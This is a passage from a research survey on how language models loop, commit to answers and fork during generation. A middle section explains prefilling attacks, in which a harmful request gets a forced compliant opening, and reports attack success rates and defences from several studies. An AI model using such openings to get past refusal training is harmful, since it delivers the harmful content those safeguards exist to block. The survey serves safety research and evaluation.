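A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the maze, each training route followed a randomly chosen arm to its end. If the arm was wrong, the route returned to the start, where an arm was again chosen at random. A perfect learner would give each of the five arms a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors tended to favour the same arms each time it returned to the start. Greedy decoding turned this slight preference into a fixed choice, so the model visited its most frequent arm 11.8 times on average and found the goal in 44% of mazes. At every positive temperature tested, it found the goal about 99% of the time.

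Pipis and colleagues saw something similar in OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer to a problem about numbers divisible by 22. The model made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain all of this, even though the model's earlier choice of an arm is in its prefix. On consecutive visits to the centre of the maze, the model's first choice stayed the same 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time. If only the first choice persisted and the other four arms came in random order, the second choice would match about a quarter of the time. The model never takes its second choice under greedy decoding, so having taken that arm before can't explain why it stays in second place.

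Greedy decoding can therefore produce a loop without any drift. If the model returns to a similar situation with similar probabilities, it makes the same choice, even if its earlier choices have not made that choice more likely.

Self-reinforcement then makes the loop harder to leave. In real reasoning models, the next-token probabilities look fairly normal when a loop begins, and the model becomes more confident as the repetitions accumulate. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first maze by adding training routes that only looped, at a rate of one in a thousand. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those routes, the probability stayed roughly constant and the model still looped, so they call self-reinforcement a catalyst and not the original cause. They retrained the maze models after Taehyun Kim pointed out a padding error. This changed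 the strength of the catalyst in the second maze but not the main conclusions.

The maze experiments show that these mechanisms can produce loops, but not how many loops in real models each one causes. Reasoning steps in real models have no clear boundaries, and several causes can act at once.

### Looping rates in 2026

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a 700-question test based on tasks they had seen cause loops, including square roots to many decimal places, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences. Statement loops were common in reasoning models and rare in other models, while numerical loops occurred in all kinds.

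Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Their figures for two families of reasoning models suggest an explanation:

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
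| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, statement loops became less common as model size increased, but numerical loops did not, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Some numerical loops may start as correct work, since many long divisions produce repeating digits.

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped on only 6.7% of problems in the same study, and most models looped on at most one of the 30. Commercial models looped less on LoopBench. With thinking switched on, the rate was 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models, and almost all of their loops were numerical.

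Models also often loop when writing lists and tables. Chen and Wang asked five open models with up to 9 billion parameters for structured output, such as JSON records, logs and lists. With the usual sampling settings, 319 of 1,800 answers looped until they reached the length limit. Phi-4-mini accounted for 119 of these and Gemma-2-9B for one. Loops were less common in prose. Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of its structured answers and in none of its prose.

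Models can also fall into loops when transcribing scanned documents. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese. They counted a page as a failure if the output contained repeated passages and reached the limit of 8,192 tokens. The failure rate was 1.4% for olmOCR-2-7B, 5.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 11.7% for GLM-OCR and 22.0% for DeepSeek-OCR. Looping pages also slow down other users' requests because they occupy memory longer. In some cases, one such page nearly doubled the computing time for a whole set of requests. Cardoso and colleagues work for Dharma-AI, which makes a competing model, and they chose a language in which some of the other models may have had little training.

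### Remedies while the model is writing

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but its effect depends on the model and the task. In Chen and Wang's tests at temperature 1 without top-p, the number of structured answers that looped to the limit fell from 59 to 24 out of 360 for Qwen3-4B, and from 54 to none for Llama-3.1-8B. But the share of Llama's answers that supplied at least 90% of the requested items also fell, from 53% to 23%. Duan and colleagues found that numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1.

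Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced partly to avoid repetition, can make a loop permanent once it has started. If p is 0.9 and the repeated token reaches a probability of 0.9, top-p removes every other token, so the repeated one is drawn with a probability of exactly 1. Chen and Wang call this extreme case of lock-in a lock. When they repeated passages by hand, top-p at 0.9 locked between 71% and 100% of them, depending on the model, while free sampling locked none.

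A loop can last just as long without a lock. After 200 repetitions under free sampling, Qwen3-8B had about a 1 in 6,300 chance of leaving a typical loop during the next repetition. At that rate, it would repeat a 20-token sentence another 150 times (3,000 tokens) in about 98% of runs.

Repetition penalties lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Whether a penalty can break a loop depends on whether it grows with each repetition. Suppose the repeated token has odds of 999 to 1 and all the alternatives are new words. Under top-p sampling with p at 0.9, no other token can be sampled until those odds fall below 9 to 1. A presence penalty of 1 applies only once, however often the token has appeared, and cuts the odds to 368 to 1. A frequency penalty of 0.5 applies again for each appearance, so after ten appearances the odds are 6.7 to 1 and other tokens can be sampled.

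Frequency penalties also penalise words that an answer needs to reuse. With a penalty of only 0.1, Llama-3.1-8B produced 43% of the requested items, down from 66%. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) tests a more selective method, DRY, which penalises a token only if it would extend a word-for-word copy of earlier text. The penalty grows exponentially with the length of the copy. With DRY, the share of steps that extended a copy of four or more tokens fell from 12.4% to 6.5%. Random changes to the probabilities, made equally often, had almost no effect.

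The two studies disagree about whether DRY worsens performance on mathematics problems. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable drop on school mathematics problems with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Chen and Wang found drops of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems with smaller models, and point out that derivations constantly reuse expressions. The difference in models may explain the disagreement. DRY also interferes with repetition that a user wants. When Chen and Wang asked for a sentence or a chorus to be repeated several times, DRY reduced the success rate from above 90% to about 10%.

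DRY also misses many loops in lists and tables. It stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks to protect formatting, so its penalty stays small in text full of these marks. Chen and Wang based the penalty on how often the same continuation had already occurred instead of on the length of the copy. Of their 1,800 structured answers, 150 looped until they reached the length limit with DRY, and one did with the count-based penalty. With this change, accuracy in mathematics returned to its usual level, but the models still failed more than half of a set of copying tasks, compared with about a quarter under the usual settings.

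### Remedies in training

Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificially repeated sentences and penalised it unless each copy became less probable than the one before. They report that the model repeated itself less and predicted ordinary text no worse. When Li and colleagues tried the method, the share of repeated word pairs fell only from 47.1% to 44.2%, though that measure also counts repetition within a sentence and between different sentences, which the method doesn't target.

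Changing the training examples can prevent loops that come from a repeated choice. In the second maze, Pipis and colleagues slightly lowered the probability that a training route would return to an arm it had already visited. The trained model then never revisited an arm under greedy decoding and solved every maze. Nobody has shown that this works as well on a real model's reasoning, where it is much harder to tell whether two steps are the same. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce looping. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its answers at temperature 0, and a version with some additional reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

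Cardoso and colleagues trained five models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. They used looping transcriptions as the worse answers. The failure rate fell in all five models. The largest relative reduction, 87.6%, was a fall from eight pages to one. The result for Gemma-3-4B is more convincing. Its failures fell from 80 pages to 20, and its transcription quality rose slightly. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failures fell from 16 pages to 7, but the quality score dropped from 0.819 to 0.793.

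## Experiments that force the opening of an answer to a harmful request

Refusals can reinforce themselves, as repeated sentences do: a model that has started to refuse tends to keep refusing. Safety researchers use prefilling to find out what happens if the answer starts differently. They send a request that the model would normally refuse, supply the first few words of an answer that seems to comply, and check whether the model still refuses.

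Ordinary safety tests can't show how a model behaves after a compliant opening. The probability of a harmful answer is roughly the probability of a compliant opening times the probability that harmful text follows it. Suppose a model opens compliantly once in 10,000 attempts, but then completes the harmful answer 60% of the time. An ordinary test would find one harmful answer in about 17,000 runs, and the model would look almost perfectly safe. Researchers can measure the 60% rate by forcing the compliant opening.

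Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) founded this line of work with *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They describe a problem they call shallow safety alignment, in which safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer.

### Where safety training changes a model

Qi and colleagues compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their aligned versions, which developers had trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities:

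$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P(x) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token x, and Q(x) is the base model's. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Suppose the only possible tokens are one that starts a refusal and one that doesn't. If the aligned model gives the refusal token 96% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is 2.05. If the aligned model gives some later token 50% and the base model gives it 45%, the divergence is 0.005.

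A version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards wrote the text for this comparison, which consisted of harmful answers to 330 requests. At each position, both models received the request and the harmful answer up to that point. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The aligned model's predictions well into a harmful answer were therefore close to those of a model that had never learned to refuse.

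Qi and colleagues also tried the reverse, giving the base models the start of a refusal. GPT-4 judged whether the resulting answers were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Forcing the answer to open with a few words of refusal made models with no safety training behave almost as safely as the aligned ones. This is probably because people who write that they can't help rarely go on to help, and a base model has learned this from their text. The judge checked only for harm, though, so a rambling or useless answer would also have counted as safe.

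Safety training can therefore succeed by making one of these openings likely and leaving the rest of the answer to the base model. The aligned models' answers fit this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

Training also does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't normally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces the harmful text that would be penalized.

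### Success by number of forced tokens

Next, Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to continue from the first few tokens of the harmful answers. The attack success rate, which was near zero without a forced opening, rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Forced tokens | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% |
| 10 | 51.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% |
| 40 | 57.0% |

Forcing the first five tokens of a harmful answer had about three quarters of the effect of forcing 40. Even after 40 tokens, the model gave harmful answers in only 57% of cases, compared with 68.6% for the base model with no forced opening, so safety training had left some resistance beyond the first few tokens. Small divergences between the two models at many later positions could add up to this resistance.

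In another experiment, Qi and colleagues limited how much further training could change the opening of an answer. Without this limit, training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's predictions, much stronger for the first five tokens than for later ones, the share rose only to 4.6%. Protecting the opening was enough to keep the model refusing in an ordinary test, but this doesn't show what the retrained model would do after a forced opening.

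The harmful answers don't seem to come from a failure to recognise harmful requests. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a probe detected harm equally well when a model refused and when a forced opening made it comply.

### Why training might change only the start

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. In training, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Training uses the gradient of this loss to adjust the model's parameters. The model computes p from a score for each possible token, and the gradient with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p. This is 0.98 when the correct token has a probability of 2%, but only 0.01 when it has a probability of 99%.

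The argument then goes as follows:

1. A base model reads a harmful request and is trained to produce a refusal. It doesn't expect the first few tokens of the refusal, so they produce a large gradient.
2. Once the refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest. Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position, it gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is tiny.
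3. At those later positions, changing the parameters can barely change the probabilities. The size of their gradient is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the scores respond to the parameters. For ε = 0.0001, the factor √(2ε) is 0.014.
4. After one training step, the model is therefore still nearly certain of the later tokens, and the same bound applies to the next step with a slightly larger ε. If the steps are small enough, this continues to the end of training.
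5. The trained model has learned to start a refusal, but its later predictions are still close to the base model's. If the base model is equally certain about how a harmful answer continues, training hardly changes that either.

Lyu and colleagues prove this both for training on example refusals and for direct preference optimisation.

The assumption in step 2 is much stronger than Lyu and colleagues' measurements support. They gave Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. Lyu and colleagues accept that the data support only a weaker version of the assumption, but point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings can express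 the same thing.

Even the softer version has a problem, because later tokens far outnumber early ones. At an average probability of 0.5, each later token still gets an average push of 0.5. One of Qi and colleagues' example refusals is 325 tokens long, so the last 320 tokens would get a total push of 160, compared with at most 5 for the first five. Later tokens could also matter less because their gradients mostly affect wording. Whether the answer says "request" or "question" doesn't affect whether it refuses, and pushes towards different wordings in different examples may partly cancel out.

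Qi and colleagues' gradient measurements give some support to the general idea. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. But that training was undoing the model's refusals, whereas Lyu and colleagues' argument is about how a model learns to refuse.

### Why depth is an incomplete diagnosis

Lyu and colleagues also found that harmful continuation can be triggered deep inside a refusal. This can't be explained only by how far safety training reaches from the start of the answer, as the term "shallow" suggests, because a model that had already written a long refusal would then be safe. A model tends to continue in the same way as the most recent text, and that text can turn harmful at any position. The remedy would be to teach models to leave a harmful passage wherever it occurs, which some training trials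 attempt.

The sensitive position can also come later in the response. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a decision to comply or refuse, then a reply. Safety training changed the models' predictions most near the decision, not at the first tokens. When Ma and colleagues forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training. This resembles the base models' behaviour after a refusal opening, except that the decisive word came after an assessment. Early tokens may therefore matter mainly because they usually indicate whether the model will help.

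### Suppression deep in the answer

A newer measurement looks directly at the tokens of unsafe answers. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, define the suppression of the token at position t as

$$\delta(t)=\ln p_{\text{before}}(y_t)-\ln p_{\text{after}}(y_t)$$

where the two probabilities come from the model before and after safety training, given the same request and the same unsafe answer up to that point. A suppression of 1 means that training made the token 2.7 times less likely. KL divergence counts any change in the predictions, while this measure considers only the unsafe token and is negative if training made it more likely.

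Kumar and colleagues took three open models with their safety training removed and retrained them with direct preference optimisation, either in the standard way or with a three-stage curriculum that went from easy pairs of answers to hard ones. Each stage of the curriculum limited how far the model could change from where the previous stage had ended, not from the original model. The researchers then averaged the suppression over 200 unsafe answers.

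Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 3.3 after standard training, which makes a typical unsafe token 27 times less likely, and 9.0 after the curriculum, which makes it about 8,100 times less likely. So even standard training had a large effect deep in the answer. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem in which later predictions barely change, and it suggests that the theorem's assumption fails for this training.

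The curriculum seems to have strengthened suppression everywhere without moving a larger share of it to later tokens, although Kumar and colleagues describe the result as deeper alignment. Total suppression over the first 128 positions roughly tripled, while suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose 2.7-fold. The unsafe answers came from the same collection as the training data, so suppression may be weaker on other kinds of harmful text.

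Resistance to forced openings improved as well:

| Model | Attack success, safety training removed | After standard training | After the curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

The remaining failures show the limits of suppression, which measures only how much less likely one particular unsafe wording has become. The model may still write the same content in other words.

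### Models that reason before answering

Researchers can also force the start of a chain of thought. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave reasoning models 313 harmful requests and made them continue from the first 200 words of another model's reasoning. The 200 words came from either the least safe or the safest of five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. GPT-4o judged only the final answers. The table gives the share that it judged safe:

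| Model | No forced start | Start from the 1.5B model | Start from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-1.5B | 14.0% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-7B | 35.9% | 20.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama-8B | 57.8% | 45.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-14B | 67.8% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen-32B | 72.2% | 35.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2% | 76.7% | 84.4% |

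Two of these results serve as a control. The 1.5B and 32B models' scores barely changed when they continued from their own reasoning, so it is the content of the supplied text, rather than the act of supplying it, that makes a model less safe. Even the 32B model's reasoning made Qwen3-4B-Thinking less safe, which makes sense because Qwen3-4B-Thinking was the safer of the two on its own.

Peng and colleagues report that the unsafe start lowered the other DeepSeek-distilled models' scores by 36.4% and that the safer start raised scores by 91.7%. These are averages of relative changes, and the second is high mainly because the smallest model started at 14.0%. In percentage points, the two effects are about equal, with a drop of 21 and a rise of 20. Flawed reasoning also made models refuse harmless requests more often and get more mathematics problems wrong, so the effect isn't specific to harmful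 requests.

Newer safety training doesn't reliably prevent these failures. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested forced openings of up to thousands of tokens. On one set of harmful requests, forcing 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens.

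Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, partly because some providers of commercial models no longer accept prefilled answers. But size alone doesn't seem to prevent these attacks. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports harmful answers from all 50 open models tested, including very large ones, though some reasoning models partly resisted generic openings.

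Training that targets the reasoning may change a model's behavior further into the answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded reasoning models for identifying harmful intent, keeping the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content, and making the two consistent. The divergence between the original and trained models stayed high deep into the response. Some of this divergence may come from a change of format, because the models first learned a fixed pattern of assessing, justifying and refusing a request. High divergence also doesn't guarantee that a model can recover from a harmful start.

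### How the judge and the opening affect the results

Many studies count an attack as successful if the model's continuation contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, scored the same experiments both this way and with a language model trained as a judge. They forced six tokens and used requests from AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests:

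| Model | Success by refusal phrases | Success by model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 29.8% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 22.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 30.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.5% | 95.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B looks far less safe than Llama-2-7B when safety is measured by refusal phrases, but slightly safer when measured by the model judge. A continuation can contain none of the listed phrases and still be harmless, for example because it changes the subject.

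Lyu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in only the next 50 tokens. A reasoning model that reconsiders after 60 tokens would count as a failure, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Qi and colleagues' 57%, which comes from GPT-4. An answer can also discuss safety and still be harmful. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), 145 of a baseline model's answers after forced openings explicitly discussed safety, but 136 of them were harmful. The discussion typically came after the harmful content. Judges that assess meaning can be fairly reliable. Kumar and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched human judgments on 93.0% of 200 answers.

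The openings are also artificial. An ordinary chat user can't write the start of the model's answer, and an aligned model would hardly ever start that way on its own. The attack success rate therefore measures what happens after a compliant opening, not how often a model gives harmful answers in normal use. The forced text often comes from another model, which raises the same doubt as planted errors do.

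A model can also give a harmful answer without a supplied opening. Qi and colleagues generated many answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat under varied sampling settings and obtained harmful ones for 54.9% of requests. They attribute this to the same weakness, since random sampling sometimes skips the usual refusal opening. But the sampling settings affect every token of an answer, so this experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the opening alone.

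## Resampling and probability measurements of where the outcome is decided

Researchers can find out which tokens mattered by keeping an answer up to a given token, resampling the rest, and repeating this at one token after another. Resampling whole answers, as Qi and colleagues did, can't show this.

### One answer, branched at every token

Bigelow and colleagues start with one answer from greedy decoding. At each position in it, they

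1. take up to ten tokens that the model might have written there, each with a probability of at least 5%
2. add each of these tokens to the original text so far and sample 30 endings
3. have a second model extract the final answer from every ending
4. average the results, weighting each token's endings by the token's probability.

Suppose a user asks how many days it is from 28 February to 3 March, and the model writes "In a normal year, it is 3 days". In a leap year, it would be 4. These numbers are invented:

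| Token written | Endings with "3 days" after it | Main alternative | Endings with "3 days" after it | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In (0.80) | 60% | There (0.20) | 65% | 61% |
| a (0.90) | 56% | most (0.10) | 96% | 60% |
| normal (0.55) | 98% | leap (0.45) | 5% | 56% |
| year (1.00) | 98% | none | | 98% |

The weighted average stays near 60% until the word "normal", where it jumps to 98%. Just before that word, 44% of endings still led to another answer. "Normal" is therefore a forking token, meaning that replacing it with a plausible alternative changes the distribution of final answers.

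Bigelow and colleagues find such jumps automatically by plotting how far the distribution has moved from its starting point and fitting straight lines to the curve. They count a change point if the data favour at least one break in the line over none by a factor of more than nine.

A second measure also covers the alternatives that the model didn't write. It is the chance of sampling the whole answer without picking a token that moves the outcome distribution by more than 0.6 in Euclidean distance. In the example, "leap" moves the distribution by 1.32, which is above the threshold, while "most" moves it by 0.57, just below it. The chance of avoiding such a token is therefore 55%.

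They applied both measures to GPT-3.5, with about 30 questions per task:

| Task | Answers with a change point | Average chance of avoiding every outcome-changing token |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 30% |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 30% | 33% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% | 18% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% | 26% |
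| Stories with one of two set endings | 7% | 27% |

The coin-flip answers had no change points, yet they had only a 20% chance of avoiding every outcome-changing token. Many unlikely alternative tokens can produce this combination. If 30 positions each have a 5% chance of an outcome-changing token, the chance of avoiding them all is 21%. But each of these tokens has a weight of only 5% in the average, so none of them changes it much.

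In one HotpotQA answer, a false statement made the correct answer unlikely. Resampling showed that the correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until token 34, where the model wrote that the American actress born on 19 June 1972 was Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. After that, almost every ending gave Mia Sara as the answer. The model then added a second false claim, about a film she was not in, which looks like a hallucination snowballing.

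Other forks happened at tokens that seem unimportant. In a problem about electricity costs, the model's most common answer was $3,528 if it opened a bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead, and both answers were wrong. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three examples from a small Llama model in which a comma, a full stop or the word "The" led to a solution that left out part of the problem. It presents them as illustrations, not as a causal analysis.

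In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), by contrast, the common forking tokens were mathematical symbols, and 83% of forks on one set of contest problems came in the middle of or right after a key reasoning step. But this method picks forks by the model's confidence, so the 83% figure reflects where the model was unsure, not which tokens changed the outcome.

Resampling has an advantage over planting errors because the model gave each alternative token a probability of at least 5%. The branches also share all their earlier text, so the chosen token must cause any real difference between their outcomes. In critical-window theory, a fork is the point where the text rules out a group of answers, which is not in itself a fault.

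### Real forks and sampling noise

The method is expensive because analyzing one answer takes about a million tokens, which cost about $2 with GPT-3.5. Even with 30 endings sampled per token, the estimates are noisy. If half of all possible endings give a particular answer, that answer's share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, measured how much of the movement in these curves is noise. Using two open models with 8 billion parameters, they sampled 1,000 endings per branch for two exam questions and 200 per branch for a set of 100 questions. With this many endings, the curves were smooth except for sharp changes at a few forks. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the number of endings, as expected from chance alone. Most of the small movements in an analysis with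 fewer endings are therefore noise. This is evidence against the outcome being sensitive to every token, though it is consistent with the existence of forks.

It also suggests a way to sample fewer endings. If the curve is nearly flat between forks, endings sampled from neighbouring positions measure almost the same thing. Their program first looks for breaks in the curve, then pools the answers from nearby positions between them. With 30 endings at every fourth token, pooling worked as well as sampling 3.3 times as many endings. The gain was about 15-fold in the flat stretches, but only about fourfold if the forks had to be located as accurately as before.

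Pooling helps least at the biggest forks. It gave no benefit at forks that moved the distribution by at least 15 percentage points, and was slightly worse than the raw data at 20 points. Sampling only every 16 tokens also reduces computation, but it misses most of the forks. Nobody has tested the method on larger models or on answers that aren't multiple choice.

### Committed and persistent failure

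Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, use a signal that takes much less compute, the token probabilities from a single answer to each question. They distinguish two ways of failing. In committed failure, a model settles on a wrong approach early, so the signs of failure should be clearest in the first part of its reasoning. In persistent uncertainty, it never settles, so the probabilities across the whole text should best predict failure.

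A simple classifier predicts whether the final answer is wrong, using ten measures of uncertainty over the first T tokens of the response, such as the average entropy and the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The experiment covers six values of T from 128 to 2,048, as well as the full text. The score, PR-AUC, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both what share of failures the classifier finds and what share of its warnings are correct. Random guessing scores about the same as the failure rate.

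Suppose a classifier scores 0.45 on the first 128 tokens, 0.58 on the first 400 and 0.52 on the full text. Thoria and colleagues would call this committed failure and put the commitment point at 400 tokens. If the scores were 0.40, 0.48 and 0.60, they would call it persistent uncertainty, with no commitment point.

This commitment point is calculated from one model's answers to a whole set of questions, so it doesn't show that any single answer was settled at token 400. Some answers might go wrong at token 50 and others at token 2,000, and the classifier might still do best with 400. Its performance can also peak without any lock-in, because many of the measures are averages, and a long stretch of routine text could dilute an early warning sign even if the outcome was still open. Checking for lock-in would require resampling from token 400.

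Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and test, including all 14 that they classified as committed failure. But they classified those 14 that way because an early window beat the full text, so the prediction could hardly fail. Choosing the best of several windows also favours early windows by chance. In the nine cases of persistent uncertainty, the full text was best in six and nearly tied in the other three.

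The average advantage of the early window was 0.013 on the 0-to-1 scale, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.020. The evidence is stronger in a few individual cases, such as Gemma4-31B on programming problems and Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics, whose own intervals excluded zero.

A common way to detect errors is to sample several answers and check whether they agree. If a model is committed to a wrong approach, it should give the same wrong answer every time, which would make agreement misleading. Thoria and colleagues tested this by sampling 15 answers per question from three models on a hard science test. Agreement scored about 0.78 for all three, including the one they classified as committed, while the uncertainty measures scored about 0.42. The committed model was only a weak case of committed failure, but the result doesn't support the idea that agreement stops working for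 such models. Combining agreement with the uncertainty measures raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045.

### Commitment that is visible only in hindsight

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, do measure commitment within a single answer. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in a five-line template that ended with a verdict of yes or no. At each token before the verdict, they calculated how probable each verdict would be if the model had to write it next:

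$$\delta=\ln\frac{P(\text{verdict yes}\mid\text{text so far})}{P(\text{verdict no}\mid\text{text so far})}$$

A δ of 2 means that "yes" gets 88% of the probability shared between the two verdicts, and a δ of −2 means that "no" gets 88%. The commitment time is the first token at which δ reaches 2 in favour of the eventual verdict and after which the preferred verdict never changes. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the verdict.

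The measure uses probabilities because the answers came from greedy decoding. Restarting greedy decoding partway through one of these answers always gives the same ending, even if the model was close to producing a different one.

| Task | Average lead in tokens | Average lead in a stricter format | Simple online rule predicts the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
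| Same task, reworded | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Same task, different words for yes and no | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

In the main test, δ often settled well before the verdict, which came after about 40 to 50 tokens. This lead was much shorter in the stricter repeat, so its length depends heavily on the template. The template also reveals the answer early. In the basic even-sum task, the model writes whether the total is even or odd on the line before the verdict, so part of the lead is the gap between writing "even" and writing "yes".

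The measure tracks the answer the model will give, even if that answer is wrong. In the comparison task, eight wrong verdicts had a commitment time, which came on average 18.6 tokens before the model wrote the verdict.

Finding the commitment time requires knowing the rest of the answer, so Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that could be applied while the model was writing. The rule stopped once δ was at least 2 in either direction and had kept the same sign for three tokens. In the three even-sum tasks, it predicted the verdict no better than chance. It usually stopped almost as soon as the model started writing, before the model had added any numbers. The preference was strong at that point, but it changed sides between two and seven times on average before the verdict.

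Zhang and colleagues made a better rule by using some of the runs to choose a threshold for each task, and by making the rule wait until the model was far enough through the template. On the remaining 19 to 29 runs per task, the rule was right 90% to 100% of the time and stopped 6 to 18 tokens before the verdict. The templates were short and fixed, and nobody has shown that such a rule works when a model reasons freely.

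### Refusal and compliance during an answer

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, follow a similar balance in answers to harmful requests. At each step, they take a model's scores for words typical of complying and subtract its scores for words typical of refusing. A positive margin means the model is leaning towards compliance. They recorded this margin for four open models under three kinds of attack, with 60 requests per combination.

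Successful and failed attacks differed within the first five tokens. The average margin over those tokens was higher in a successful attack than in a failed one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The margin favoured compliance before the answer began but refusal on average during the answer in 40.0% of failed attacks and only 7.7% of successful ones.

These figures are weaker evidence of early commitment than they look. If the first five tokens are "I cannot help with", the measure largely detects a refusal that is already there. The 77% also pools all the models and attacks, although Park and colleagues point out that the same margin can mean different things in different models, so part of the result may reflect which model was answering. The fixed word list can also miss refusals that use different wording.

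A rule that stopped suspicious answers after a few tokens cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on ordinary harmless questions. But it had no effect in any of the four models on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In those cases, whatever made the model comply may have happened before the answer began.

### Models that fill in blanks

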